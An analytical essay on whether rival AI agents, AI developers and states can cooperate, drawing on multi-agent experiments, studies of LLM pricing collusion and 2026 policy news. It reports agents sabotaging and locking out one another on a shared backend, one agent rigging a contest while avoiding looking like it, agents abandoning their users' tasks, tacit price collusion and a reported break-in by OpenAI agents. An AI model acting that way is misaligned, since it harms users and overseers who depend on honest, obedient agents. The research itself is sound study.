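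Joining groups had a more mixed effect. The seven agents usually split into two opposed groups of three and one loner, which limits how many request the resource at once. With 15 agents, joining groups reduced overloads by 11.9 percentage points when C/N was 0.40 but increased them by 8.9 points when it was 0.67. Johnson concludes that seven electric cars sharing two charging stations should run the same cheap software, while seven cars sharing five stations would do better with varied models that learn.

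The crossing point may owe a lot to the design. The seven dispositions start out evenly spread between 0 and 1. If the models make similar forecasts, the followers and the contrarians cancel out, and about half the agents ask whatever the capacity is. We can see what this alone would do by comparing Johnson's coins with seven fair coins:

| Capacity | C/N | Overloads with coins set to C/N | Overloads with fair coins |
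|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 0.29 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.57 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.71 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 0.86 | 34% | 1% |

Agents with no intelligence, which flip a fair coin to decide whether to ask, also do worse at ratios below one half and better above it. Their 94% at a capacity of one is close to the 91.5% that Johnson measured. Learning and grouping clearly change the details, and for agents inclined to ask, the reversal might well come at a different ratio.

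Setting the coins to C/N also uses information that the other agents lack, so the result may reflect the value of knowing the capacity more than the dangers of intelligence. The measure also counts only overloads. At a capacity of five, seven fair coins rarely overload the system, but on average they leave 1.5 units unused.

Even so, the practical advice to work out the ratio in advance and have the agents randomise accordingly seems sound for an operator that controls them all. Rivals would need a way to enforce the randomising, since each could gain by asking more often.

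### Copies, hints and missing stakes

Most of these groups are copies of one model. That probably makes it easier to agree on a catch limit, because one copy is likely to accept another's proposal, but it makes taking turns harder when the copies can't talk. Rival firms would more likely use different models with different private instructions. The mixed groups on the lake are slightly closer to that situation, although all five agents had the same instructions.

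Prompt wording affected the results so much that a survival rate seems to describe a model and its prompt together, not the model alone. An operator that writes every agent's instructions could use this effect by stating the safe limit in them. But rival operators write their own agents' instructions, and one may tell its agent to ignore the limit.

The models may also have seen the game in training, because overfishing is the textbook example of a commons and later models could have trained on discussions of GovSim, which has been public since 2024. Good results on the lake may therefore partly reflect memory. Older models also succeeded with household rubbish, a less standard example, which suggests that success doesn't depend on recognising the textbook case. GPT-4o-mini's behaviour as king suggests that having the right answer doesn't guarantee success.

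Finally, nothing happens to a language model when the fisher it plays starves. The model produces text that fits its role and instructions, so the simulations don't show what it would do to protect something it needed, whether or not the lake survives. In real systems, the owners bear the losses. A company whose agent keeps crashing a shared server loses money and can rewrite the agent's instructions the same day. None of these simulations includes such an owner.

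## Tests on working computer systems: congestion, sabotage, truces and collusion

In most simulations of a shared lake or reserve, an agent can do little more than choose a number and talk. An agent with access to real computers can also start programs that keep running on their own, change other agents' files and lock other agents out. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes several tests of such agents, all of them Claude models. Anthropic develops Claude, so it has a commercial interest in the results. It also chose which results to publish, though many of those it published are unflattering.

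### A flooded job queue

In one experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They soon set up background programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

The temptation is the same as on the four-agent server, but automation makes it stronger because sending an extra request takes almost no effort. Suppose ten agents each ask once a second, and a free place goes to whichever request arrives next. Each agent has a 10% chance of getting it. An agent that asks 30 times a second raises its chance to 30/39, or about 77%. If all ten do this, each is back to 10%, and the system must handle 300 requests a second instead of 10.

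Anthropic doesn't say how many jobs the system could have accepted without the flood of requests, so the 117 it did accept may be a small fraction of its capacity or close to all of it. The agents wasted a great deal of effort on those requests, but we can't tell from the number of requests how much useful work was lost.

### Why copies of one model fail together

An LLM agent's choices depend on its underlying model, the software around it and the text it has received. When these are similar, agents tend to choose alike even if they have many options. When Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time on building a computer game, 18 of them chose the same name for their code branch. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could talk to each other all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same moment, which lowered their rewards.

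Similar agents are more likely to make the same mistake at the same time, even if each one makes mistakes no more often. Suppose 30 agents share a queue that can handle ten immediate retries, and each agent has a 10% chance of retrying immediately after a failure. On average, three will do so. If they choose independently, more than ten will retry less than once in 10,000 times. If they are perfect copies in the same situation, all 30 will retry one time in ten and overload the queue, even though the average is still three.

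Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than this because they will have different histories and models. Still, competing firms may rent the same model without knowing it, and Reid and colleagues warn that on an open network no firm can check how many others depend on its model. They also describe how similar shopping agents could destabilise a market. When one seller cuts its price slightly, all the agents switch to it. The seller raises its price in response to the surge in demand, and the agents all leave for the next seller, which does the same. A compulsory delay between an agent's decision and its purchase would slow this cycle.

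An operator could make each agent wait a random time before it retries the job queue. Ordinary software should pick the delay, because agents that choose the same branch name may also choose the same "random" number. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules, but expects its success to depend on the agents' prompts and motivations and on the model.

A forum would also let a rival lie about how urgent its job is. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. At higher rates, Mythos 5, one of the newest models tested, stayed near 85% accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

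### Three agents and one backend

Agents can avoid some conflicts by dividing up the work. When Anthropic had up to 80 agents build a game together, two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, proposed many conflicting changes, which they then abandoned. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview mostly kept to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 shared files extensively and still got most of its changes accepted.

Anthropic also tested a conflict that agents couldn't divide up in this way. It assigned three copies of one model to rewrite the same Python backend (the part of an online service that runs on a server), each in a different language. It didn't tell any copy about the others. Each copy had its own virtual machine (a simulated computer), and the backend ran on a fourth. Anthropic ran 120 episodes for each model and watched each episode for four hours.

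All the models it tested soon treated the other agents as deliberate opponents. They sabotaged one another's work and took steps to protect and disguise their own. Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds:

- force, when an agent locked the others out
- passivity, when all but one agent refused to take part
- truce, when all three agreed on a way to end the conflict
- no settlement

Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. With Mythos 5, about 118 of 120 episodes (98%) ended in a truce.

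Chance can't plausibly explain a gap this large, but the figure counts only how each episode ended. In some episodes with Mythos models, one agent first won by force, but the agents later undid the lockout and agreed to a truce. Anthropic concludes that its more capable models are not always more cooperative and can use force sooner. As on the simulated lake, the agents may also have agreed more easily because they were copies of one model.

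In many of the successful episodes, the agents concluded that the others had conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. They then removed their sabotage, explained the problem and asked a human to step in. They had to correct a false belief about each other, but they didn't have to adopt each other's goals. Misplaced suspicion, which can also ruin a stag hunt, may have caused much of the fighting here. If so, an operator could prevent a lot of it by telling agents at the start who else is working on the system and why.

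The agents also had a kind of common interest, since nobody benefits from a backend that never works. In one episode, Mythos Preview weighed locking out the others against an endless fight that would make the service unusable. An agent can therefore use concern for the service to justify force as well as a truce.

### When agents settle for their users

In several episodes, the Mythos 5 agents held a contest to compare how well the backend performed in each language, and gave the winner control of the code. The Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping." Rust won, and the Go and TypeScript agents gave up the tasks their users had set.

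Suppose three agents each value winning at 1. If they fight, each loses c and has an equal chance of winning. An agent expects 1/3 from a fair contest and 1/3 − c from a fight, so all three prefer the contest. But once an agent has lost the contest, it gets 0 if it concedes and expects 1/3 − c if it starts fighting again. If c is below 1/3, an agent that cares only about its own task would break the deal, and nothing in the experiment forced it to keep its word. The losers may have conceded because they expected a fight to do them too much damage, or because training had given them a tendency to honour agreements.

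The choice of measures also matters. If the measures gave Rust an 80% chance of winning and the other two 10% each, those two would do better to fight unless c was at least 0.23.

The agents cooperated with each other but disobeyed two of the three users. Two users were going to be disappointed anyway, since the backend could end up in only one language. The problem is that the agents chose which two. A lawyer may know that a settlement is better than a trial but still needs the client's approval before accepting it. Stopping the fight and asking a human therefore seems better than holding a contest, unless the users have allowed their agents to settle such disputes. Anthropic counts both as truces, so the 98% figure doesn't show how often the agents left the decision to the users. Axios reports in *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* that agents in other experiments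 have also cooperated against their operators' wishes.

### Alliances without enforcement

Rivals may also cooperate briefly while each still hopes to win. In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in a board game based on Risk. The game is a simulation, not a working system, but agents can bargain freely in it. Four players fight over 12 territories, and each has a secret objective to capture two regions. A player can see only its own territories and those next to them. Once a turn, it can open a private conversation of up to eight messages with one rival. They can share information, send troops or promise not to attack each other, but no rule makes them keep a promise.

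Cooperation helped even though only one player could win. The agents won 22.2% of games under the normal rules and 12.3% when they couldn't negotiate. They kept about 70% of their agreements. People playing from the same starting positions kept 65%, a difference that could be due to chance. One model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, kept 78%, significantly more than people did.

Deception also worked. When O'Neill and colleagues told an agent to deceive its rivals where necessary, it used deception in 83% of its negotiations, up from 21%. It kept 62% of its agreements instead of 71%, but won 32.7% of games. Its rivals evidently didn't punish it enough to make honesty the better strategy.

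Whether a 70% chance that each rival keeps its word is enough to justify cooperating depends on the risk of collapse. Suppose a player in the collective-risk game needs all five others to pay, and each independently keeps its promise 70% of the time. The chance that all five pay is about 17%. That is enough to justify paying when the risk of collapse is 90%, because the player needs only 11% confidence that the others will pay, but not when the risk is 75%, which raises the requirement to 33%. Agents might keep more promises when breaking one could destroy something they all need than they do in the board game, where a betrayal can win outright.

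### From a truce to a price floor

Anthropic also placed three to eight agents in a pricing game. All paid the same wholesale price, and each had to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One argued in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin." When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board.

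Matching prices alone don't prove collusion, because sellers with equal costs would also charge the same price if competition drove prices down to cost. Anthropic says the agents still colluded without the channel, but gives no figures for how far their prices were above the competitive level.

Researchers had found similar behaviour before large language models came into use. In "Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion" (2020), Emilio Calvano and colleagues had simple programs set prices repeatedly using Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how much each action will earn. The programs learned to charge high prices and to punish a rival that cut its price. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) recounts a later study by Fish and colleagues, in which LLM agents reached high prices without being told to collude. Changing the wording of their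 prompts didn't prevent it.

More recent experiments show that this depends heavily on who the sellers are. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used agents built on DeepSeek-R1, an open model, and instructed the "patient" ones to care about long-run profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
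| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One patient agent and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences in time horizons, data and algorithms weakened collusion, but a difference in model size did not. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. The result for five sellers seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding, which covers groups of up to eight. Anthropic used different models and gave its sellers an exact public list of prices, and either could explain the conflicting results.

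Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that the way a firm sets up its agent also affects whether prices stay high. Agents that saw a full history of rivals' prices and chose a new price every period could keep prices high, even when customers bought from the cheapest seller. When agents received summaries of their own profits, updated their pricing only occasionally and faced copies of themselves, they moved towards the competitive price. Most of the older learning programs in the study also ended near that price.

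High prices also don't show that anyone is enforcing them. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, copied a running market, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price, and compared the rival's response with what the rival did in the original. Of nine LLM pricing agents that were instructed but not trained, only GPT-5.2 punished the cut. It matched a 10% cut in full but reached cartel-like prices in only 2 of 8 sessions.

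Tran and Yu also trained two versions of a small model, one against a rival that copied its last price and the other against a rival that kept undercutting it. Each version then played against a copy of itself. Both pairs could earn about one and a half times the competitive profit, but the first pair ignored price cuts and the second matched them. The second pair's matching made a 10% cut unprofitable in only four of nine training runs. Customers pay the same high price either way, but if nobody enforces that price, a single seller that learns to undercut could bring it down. An enforced cartel gives sellers a reason not to undercut.

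The operator of a shared server could use the same test by copying the system, making one agent exceed its limit and seeing whether the others respond. If none does, the agents may be holding back only out of habit, and a newcomer without that habit could exploit them.

### One channel, two uses

A communication channel can help rivals either protect a server or keep prices high, as can a public log of users' actions. Agents used discussion to propose a maximum catch on the simulated lake and a minimum price in the pricing game. A program that carries the messages can't identify which agreement is good for outsiders without information about what the numbers refer to.

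An operator can reduce agents' need to communicate by setting quotas itself, and it can also restrict what they say. Reid and colleagues recommend messages in a fixed format, which leave less room for open collusion. If agents may send only the number of requests they need next minute, from 0 to 100, they still have 101 possible messages, enough to suggest a price to the nearest dollar. If they must ask in blocks of 25, they have only five. This slows secret signalling but doesn't prevent it, because three messages in a row can stand for 125 different prices.

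Another option is to limit what rivals learn about each other. The users of a server could see its total load while only the operator sees each user's record. This fits the finding by Keppo and colleagues that unequal access to data weakens collusion. *Institutional AI* (2026) also notes that collusion among Q-learning programs depends on timing and what they can observe. However, users who can't see one another's records have to trust the operator to catch cheats.

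None of this stops sellers from reading public prices, which customers need to see. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations that found margins about 36% higher after local rivals adopted pricing algorithms, even though the algorithms had no direct way to communicate. Separating technical from commercial communication can make explicit deals harder, but a regulator would still have to watch the prices.

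Watching prices also produces false alarms. Tran and Yu calculate that in their pricing game, even a seller that maximises only its current profit cuts its price by 29% to 44% of a rival's cut, so prices that move together are weak evidence of a cartel. Agents' written responses can also mislead. GPT-5.2 wrote about price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses and did retaliate, but some other agents wrote about them and never retaliated. Reid and colleagues recommend reviewing agents' written reasoning, but warn that training agents to avoid suspicious messages could push collusion into hidden channels.

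### Rules for agents of different organisations

When one company owns every agent, it can change their instructions or switch them off. Where several companies share a system, Reid and colleagues propose two more layers of control. The companies would sign an agreement about how their agents may behave, and the system itself would enforce as much of it as possible. Reid and colleagues don't think voluntary restraint is enough, because a company that tells its agents to hold back will lose capacity to companies that don't.

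The system could set a quota for each company or charge for each request. On the job queue, even a small charge would give agents a reason not to ask 30 times a second. But a quota has to apply to each company rather than each agent. Suppose four companies share 100 requests a minute, divided equally among registered agents. If one company registers three agents and the others register one each, that company gets 50 requests and the others get about 17 each. Reid and colleagues therefore want every agent to have a verifiable link to its owner.

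They also propose a shared log in which each company signs the record of what its own agents did. The signature prevents the company from later denying that it made the record, though it doesn't prove that the record is true. Joint monitoring can catch overloads that no single company would notice from its own records, and the companies can specify in their agreement who will settle disputes. Because an agent suffers no real consequences for breaking a rule, sanctions should fall on its owner. They could start with slower service and rise to suspension for repeated offences, much as penalties rise in the long-lived commons that Ostrom studied.

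For emergencies, Reid and colleagues recommend automatic circuit breakers that slow agents down and eventually pause the system if total use gets too high. They would keep the trigger levels secret so agents can't game them. The drawback is that people in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments cooperated much better when they knew exactly where the threshold was. A published quota with strict enforcement seems a better first defence, with secret triggers in reserve for attacks the quota doesn't stop.

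Simpler limits would have helped in the fight over the backend. If no agent had been able to change another's access, none could have won by locking the others out. The backend's owner could also have required human approval before any agent replaced the running version. That would have slowed all three agents down, but it would have exposed the conflicting instructions at the first attempted replacement.

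Reid and colleagues analyse the controls without testing them, so they can't say how much each one would help. Rival companies could supply some of that evidence by testing their agents together, but each might hesitate to reveal how its agent works. Companies that agree on such rules must also comply with competition law. On the open Internet, nobody can require every agent's owner to sign an agreement. A company can still limit how fast its own agents act, how much they spend and which outside agents they deal with, but it can't stop a stranger's agents from flooding a shared system.

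## Case reports: rival AI developers and rival states

AI developers compete for customers and staff, but they all need working networks, secure encryption and a public that lets them operate. A bad accident at one company could bring tighter rules for all of them. Rival states also share an interest in avoiding a war that neither side wants.

News reports about rival AI developers and rival states often don't distinguish between talks, pledges and binding agreements. Parties in talks have promised nothing yet. A pledge is a promise that nobody can enforce, while a binding agreement gives the other side a legal claim or a formal right to respond.

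### What Cold War rivals could check

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode a long message from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. The next June, the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype line, known as the hotline. Each promised only to keep its end working and to pass messages on promptly. Neither could check whether a message was true, but the line helped when both wanted to avoid a misunderstanding. When Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty* in June 1967, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft he was sending would only investigate. Neither government had much to gain by ignoring the line, so the agreement needed no penalty.

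The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet missile defenses. Each side feared that if the other could shoot down most incoming missiles, it might strike first and survive the retaliation. Each would then have built more missiles to get through the other's defenses. The treaty let each side defend two areas with up to 100 launchers apiece, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one area. The two sides checked on each other by satellite, promised not to interfere with these checks, and took complaints to a joint commission.

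In 1983 the United States detected a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and dismantled the radar. The United States could tolerate a six-year delay because a single radar could not win a war, and it could have built more defences of its own in reply.

Either side could leave the ABM Treaty with six months' notice, and the United States left in June 2002. It wanted defences against smaller states such as North Korea, and Russia was much weaker than the Soviet Union had been. Russia responded by declaring itself no longer bound by START II, a nuclear arms treaty that had never come into force, so the United States lost little by leaving. The ABM Treaty had lasted 30 years and ended much as Rawls would expect of a modus vivendi, after the balance of power had shifted.

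Cyberattacks are much harder to limit this way. In 2015 a United Nations group of experts from 20 states, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on a voluntary norm for peacetime. Under it, states should not intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure with cyberattacks or knowingly support others who do. The General Assembly endorsed the group's report on 23 December 2015, the same day that hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine.

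In 2020, nearly five years after that attack, American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over it and over NotPetya, a destructive program that spread from Ukraine in 2017 and did an estimated $10 billion of damage worldwide. Russia denied involvement, and the program hit Russian companies too. Sanctions and indictments have increased the penalties for breaking the norm, but evidently not enough to prevent breaches. The norm also leaves room for states to prepare attacks. American agencies say that Chinese state hackers have gained access to networks that run essential services in the United States, which China denies. Access alone damages nothing, so it may not count as a breach.

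### Promises to hold back

Anthropic's safety policy once committed the company to pausing development if its safeguards fell short. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had weakened this promise and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

The change makes sense for a company acting alone, because if it paused while its rivals continued, it would fall behind and do little to reduce the danger. But if every developer adopted the same rule, at most one could have a significant lead, and in a close race nobody would have to pause, even though that is when each has the most reason to cut corners. A promise to pause if named rivals also paused would work more like the mediator that cooperates only when both companies delegate to it, and it would give the rivals a reason to join. Outsiders would also struggle to check whether Anthropic had a lead,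 since developers keep their newest models secret. Breaking the policy would mainly damage Anthropic's reputation, and the company has shown that it can rewrite the policy instead.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a plan for slowing down the most advanced AI development. He committed Anthropic to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops, according to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026). Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said it would do the same. Amodei left common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress for companies and governments to coordinate later. This resembles the experiment in which many students bought all the cheap chips and none of the expensive ones, because letting evaluators in harms a developer far less than falling behind a rival.

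The two companies have carried out the pledge on different terms. Anthropic gave employee-level access to researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI шукає загрози у власному ШІ*. OpenAI signed agreements in November with METR and three other evaluators, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. When an evaluation calls for it, they may see material including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

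Apollo's project will put six people inside OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models secretly work against their developers. The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж* reports that OpenAI may withhold material for security, technical or commercial reasons. OpenAI may also require Apollo to remove confidential data and some evidence from its reports, but it can't suppress a conclusion for being unflattering. According to RBC-Ukraine, leaders of some evaluation groups think OpenAI's terms are still far from employee-level access.

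These agreements are between OpenAI and its evaluators. If OpenAI cut off access, Anthropic could withdraw its own offer but would have no legal claim against OpenAI. A rival also learns only what the evaluators publish, perhaps months after the event. By then one company may be so far ahead that the others can no longer threaten it with anything. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told Huamani and Chan that until the companies fix and publish their commitments, such audits remain voluntary and under company control.

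The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading developers signed on 29 September, is also voluntary. Some state laws do bind developers. Tam explains in *United States* that California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and that Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. Bills in Congress would add national audits and a way to shut down dangerous systems, but none had become law by late November.

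### The calls of 30 November

On 30 November, the leaders of both companies repeated their calls for tighter rules. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) describes the proposals. Amodei wants Congress to consider mandatory audits and a 60-to-90-day pause before a developer can use a new model to build the next one. He also suggests letting the government block training or releases. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman call for shared limits on how far AI systems may surpass humans, and want developers to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold.

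Nobody knows at what level of ability an AI system would escape human control, or whether there is one sharp level. An agreed limit could stand in for the unknown one, like the cutoff that a server's operator announces. Of the two proposals, the 60-day one would be easier to check, because an evaluator with access to a company's records can count the days. People would probably disagree about how much smarter than humans a system is.

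Grande (2026) notes in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* that both leaders could point to recent pauses of their own. Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks. That is better evidence of restraint than an essay, because delay costs money. But a company may pause only because it fears its own accidents. During the summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general called the break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A developer facing lawsuits like this may benefit from slowing down regardless of what its rivals do, in which case its pause is weak evidence of cooperation.

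Encryption is a clearer case of rivals protecting something they share. Anthropic disclosed on 30 November that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. Experts said the attack needed impractical amounts of computing power. Anthropic and OpenAI then issued a joint statement about weaknesses their unreleased models had found. According to iDNES.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI*, the companies said they had informed the American government, restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret.

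Each company could see the benefit without sharing the other's goals. Both rely on encryption to protect their models, and a careless publication by either could have helped attackers against both. Neither had much temptation to publish, since keeping quiet meant giving up little business. Outsiders can't easily check what the companies withheld, so the public has to take much of this account on trust.

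### Talks about testing each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. Mint reports that Anthropic's models were more likely to deceive testers by denying that they had broken rules, while OpenAI's were more likely to help with harmful requests. In September 2026, the companies were reported to be discussing a legally binding version of this testing. According to *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026), each company would test the other's commercial models through an API, the interface that customers' software uses, and neither would keep the other's data.

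The reports disagree about how far the talks got, so it is safest to say only that the companies held talks. Rai describes continuing negotiations, while the headline of the original report, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*, says only that the companies came close. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) claims that they dropped the deal after it reached the contract stage.

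A competitor could be a good tester because it has the skill to find faults and a strong motive to look for them, but it also has a motive to exaggerate them. The ban on keeping data would protect trade secrets but could make a disputed finding hard to prove later. Each company could stop cooperating as soon as the other did, and a contract would also let it go to court. However, the tests would cover only models already on sale. They would exclude the companies' most powerful internal models, which many employees at both companies think are no longer safe to release, according to Ya Libnan.

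### The US-China channel for AI incidents

At a summit in September 2026, President Trump and China's President Xi agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold regular talks on AI. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described the channel as something the two countries were creating. Each country would use it to notify the other quickly about serious incidents involving its models, according to Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026).

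Such a channel could do what the hotline did in 1967. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power company's network without being told to, Washington would want to assure Beijing that this was not an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes a researcher who thinks it is unclear how either government could give that assurance today. It also quotes an investor who asks what would count as an "incident" and who would answer at each end. Without a definition, a government that stays silent about an event can always say that it didn't qualify. The other side might never learn of the event, and neither government has named a penalty for staying silent.

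Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains that agreement. China's state news agency quoted Xi as saying, less specifically, that the two countries should ensure that AI stays under human control. Even a written promise would be hard to check, because satellite photos can show a radar but not whether an officer considered a computer's recommendation before pressing a button.

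The two countries kept competing throughout. In the same week, the American government moved to tighten China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese users rent in other countries. Bessent called the American lead in AI the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. This looks like concern about relative gains, and it limits what the two can agree on, because a shared slowdown might give one side an advantage in a way that a shared warning line mostly doesn't.

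Amodei roughly ranks possible agreements between states from most to least feasible: a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons; joint standards for testing models before release; a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves; and a full pause. He compares the speed limit to Cold War caps on missiles, which left each side able to deter the other. The comparison helps explain why rivals might accept a cap, but missile launchers are much easier to count than improvements to software.

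### Where the conditions for cooperation hold

Theory and experiments suggest that rivals cooperate more easily when they can see each other's conduct, expect to keep dealing with each other, have similar amounts at stake and know where the limit is.

| Arrangement | Status | Can rivals see a breach? | Will they keep dealing? | Similar stakes? | Known limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | Binding until 2002 | Usually, by satellite | Yes | In 1972, less so by 2001 | Yes, a number of launchers |
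| UN norm on infrastructure | Pledge | They see damage, but often not who caused it | Yes | No, some depend more on networks | Only loosely |
| Access for evaluators | Pledges, with separate contracts | Only if evaluators publish it | Probably | Roughly | No agreed minimum |
| Testing each other's models | Talks | Yes, if access stops | Probably | Roughly | Only if a contract sets one |
| Joint slowdown by developers | Proposal | Poorly without inspectors | Unless one pulls far ahead | No | Only if they agree on one |
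| US-China incident channel | Agreed in outline | Only if the incident comes out | Yes | Unclear | No definition of an incident |

These are rough judgments, and an arrangement doesn't always need every condition. The hotline worked without visible conduct or a limit because neither side gained much by abusing it. A joint slowdown needs far more because a company that secretly kept going could gain a lot.

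Unequal stakes may be the hardest problem for developers. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a September estimate by Mozilla that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the leading closed American models by just over four months. Many of these open-weight models come from China. If their developers ignored a 60- to 90-day pause and American companies made no progress during it, American companies would lose about half to three-quarters of that lead. The real loss would be smaller, because Amodei's proposal would stop companies only from using a new model to build the next one, but whoever was ahead would still bear most of it.

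Repeated dealings between governments also depend on who is in charge. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November and expected to meet again in December, but Trump told Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge." The ABM Treaty survived several changes of leader on both sides before an American president ended it.

### Safety agreement or cartel?

When competitors agree to slow down, they also agree to hold back products, and such agreements are suspect under competition law. As on the four-agent server, a limit may protect the system or only keep prices high.

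AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* argues that AI developers cooperate on safety in the same areas where they compete. A company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a rival's model reaches the market. Under the rule of reason, the usual legal test, a court asks whether the cooperation stays close to its stated purpose and how it affects competition. Critics therefore don't have to prove that anyone is lying about safety. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further, calling the developers' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, objects that a few powerful companies in one country would write the rules for everyone. Cohere competes with those companies, so he has an interest in the dispute too.

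Others, including the lawyer Evan Miller in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, think existing law leaves enough room for honest cooperation. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) reports that OpenAI has said it doesn't need to wait for an exemption before working on safety, and that its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, compares such work to airlines' cooperation on safety. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of a panel of antitrust experts opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. The Chamber doesn't name the experts or give a count, so this is a rough guide to opinion.

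One of them cites a 1978 Supreme Court case that shows where existing law becomes less helpful. The National Society of Professional Engineers had banned competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected the idea that competition itself was the danger. Developers who agreed to slow down because racing is unsafe would be making a similar argument.

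The best reason for an explicit antitrust exemption is that fear of a lawsuit may keep companies from even useful cooperation. The government withdrew its guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by the summer of 2026. A bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would protect only the sharing of data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, developers have asked for a much broader exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

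The narrow exemption seems easier to defend, because rivals that share a warning about an attack can still compete on everything they sell. Contracts with outside evaluators need no agreement between rivals. An exemption would matter most for a joint slowdown, but a false claim about safety would also harm customers most in that case.

Congress could avoid much of this problem by ordering the slowdown itself, as Amodei now proposes, since companies that obey the same law don't need a deal with one another. They could still help write the law in their own favour. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large developers can absorb the fixed cost of compliance more easily than small ones. Lawmakers could exempt small developers, but safety advocates warn that small models can be dangerous too, especially when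 anyone can download them and remove their safeguards.
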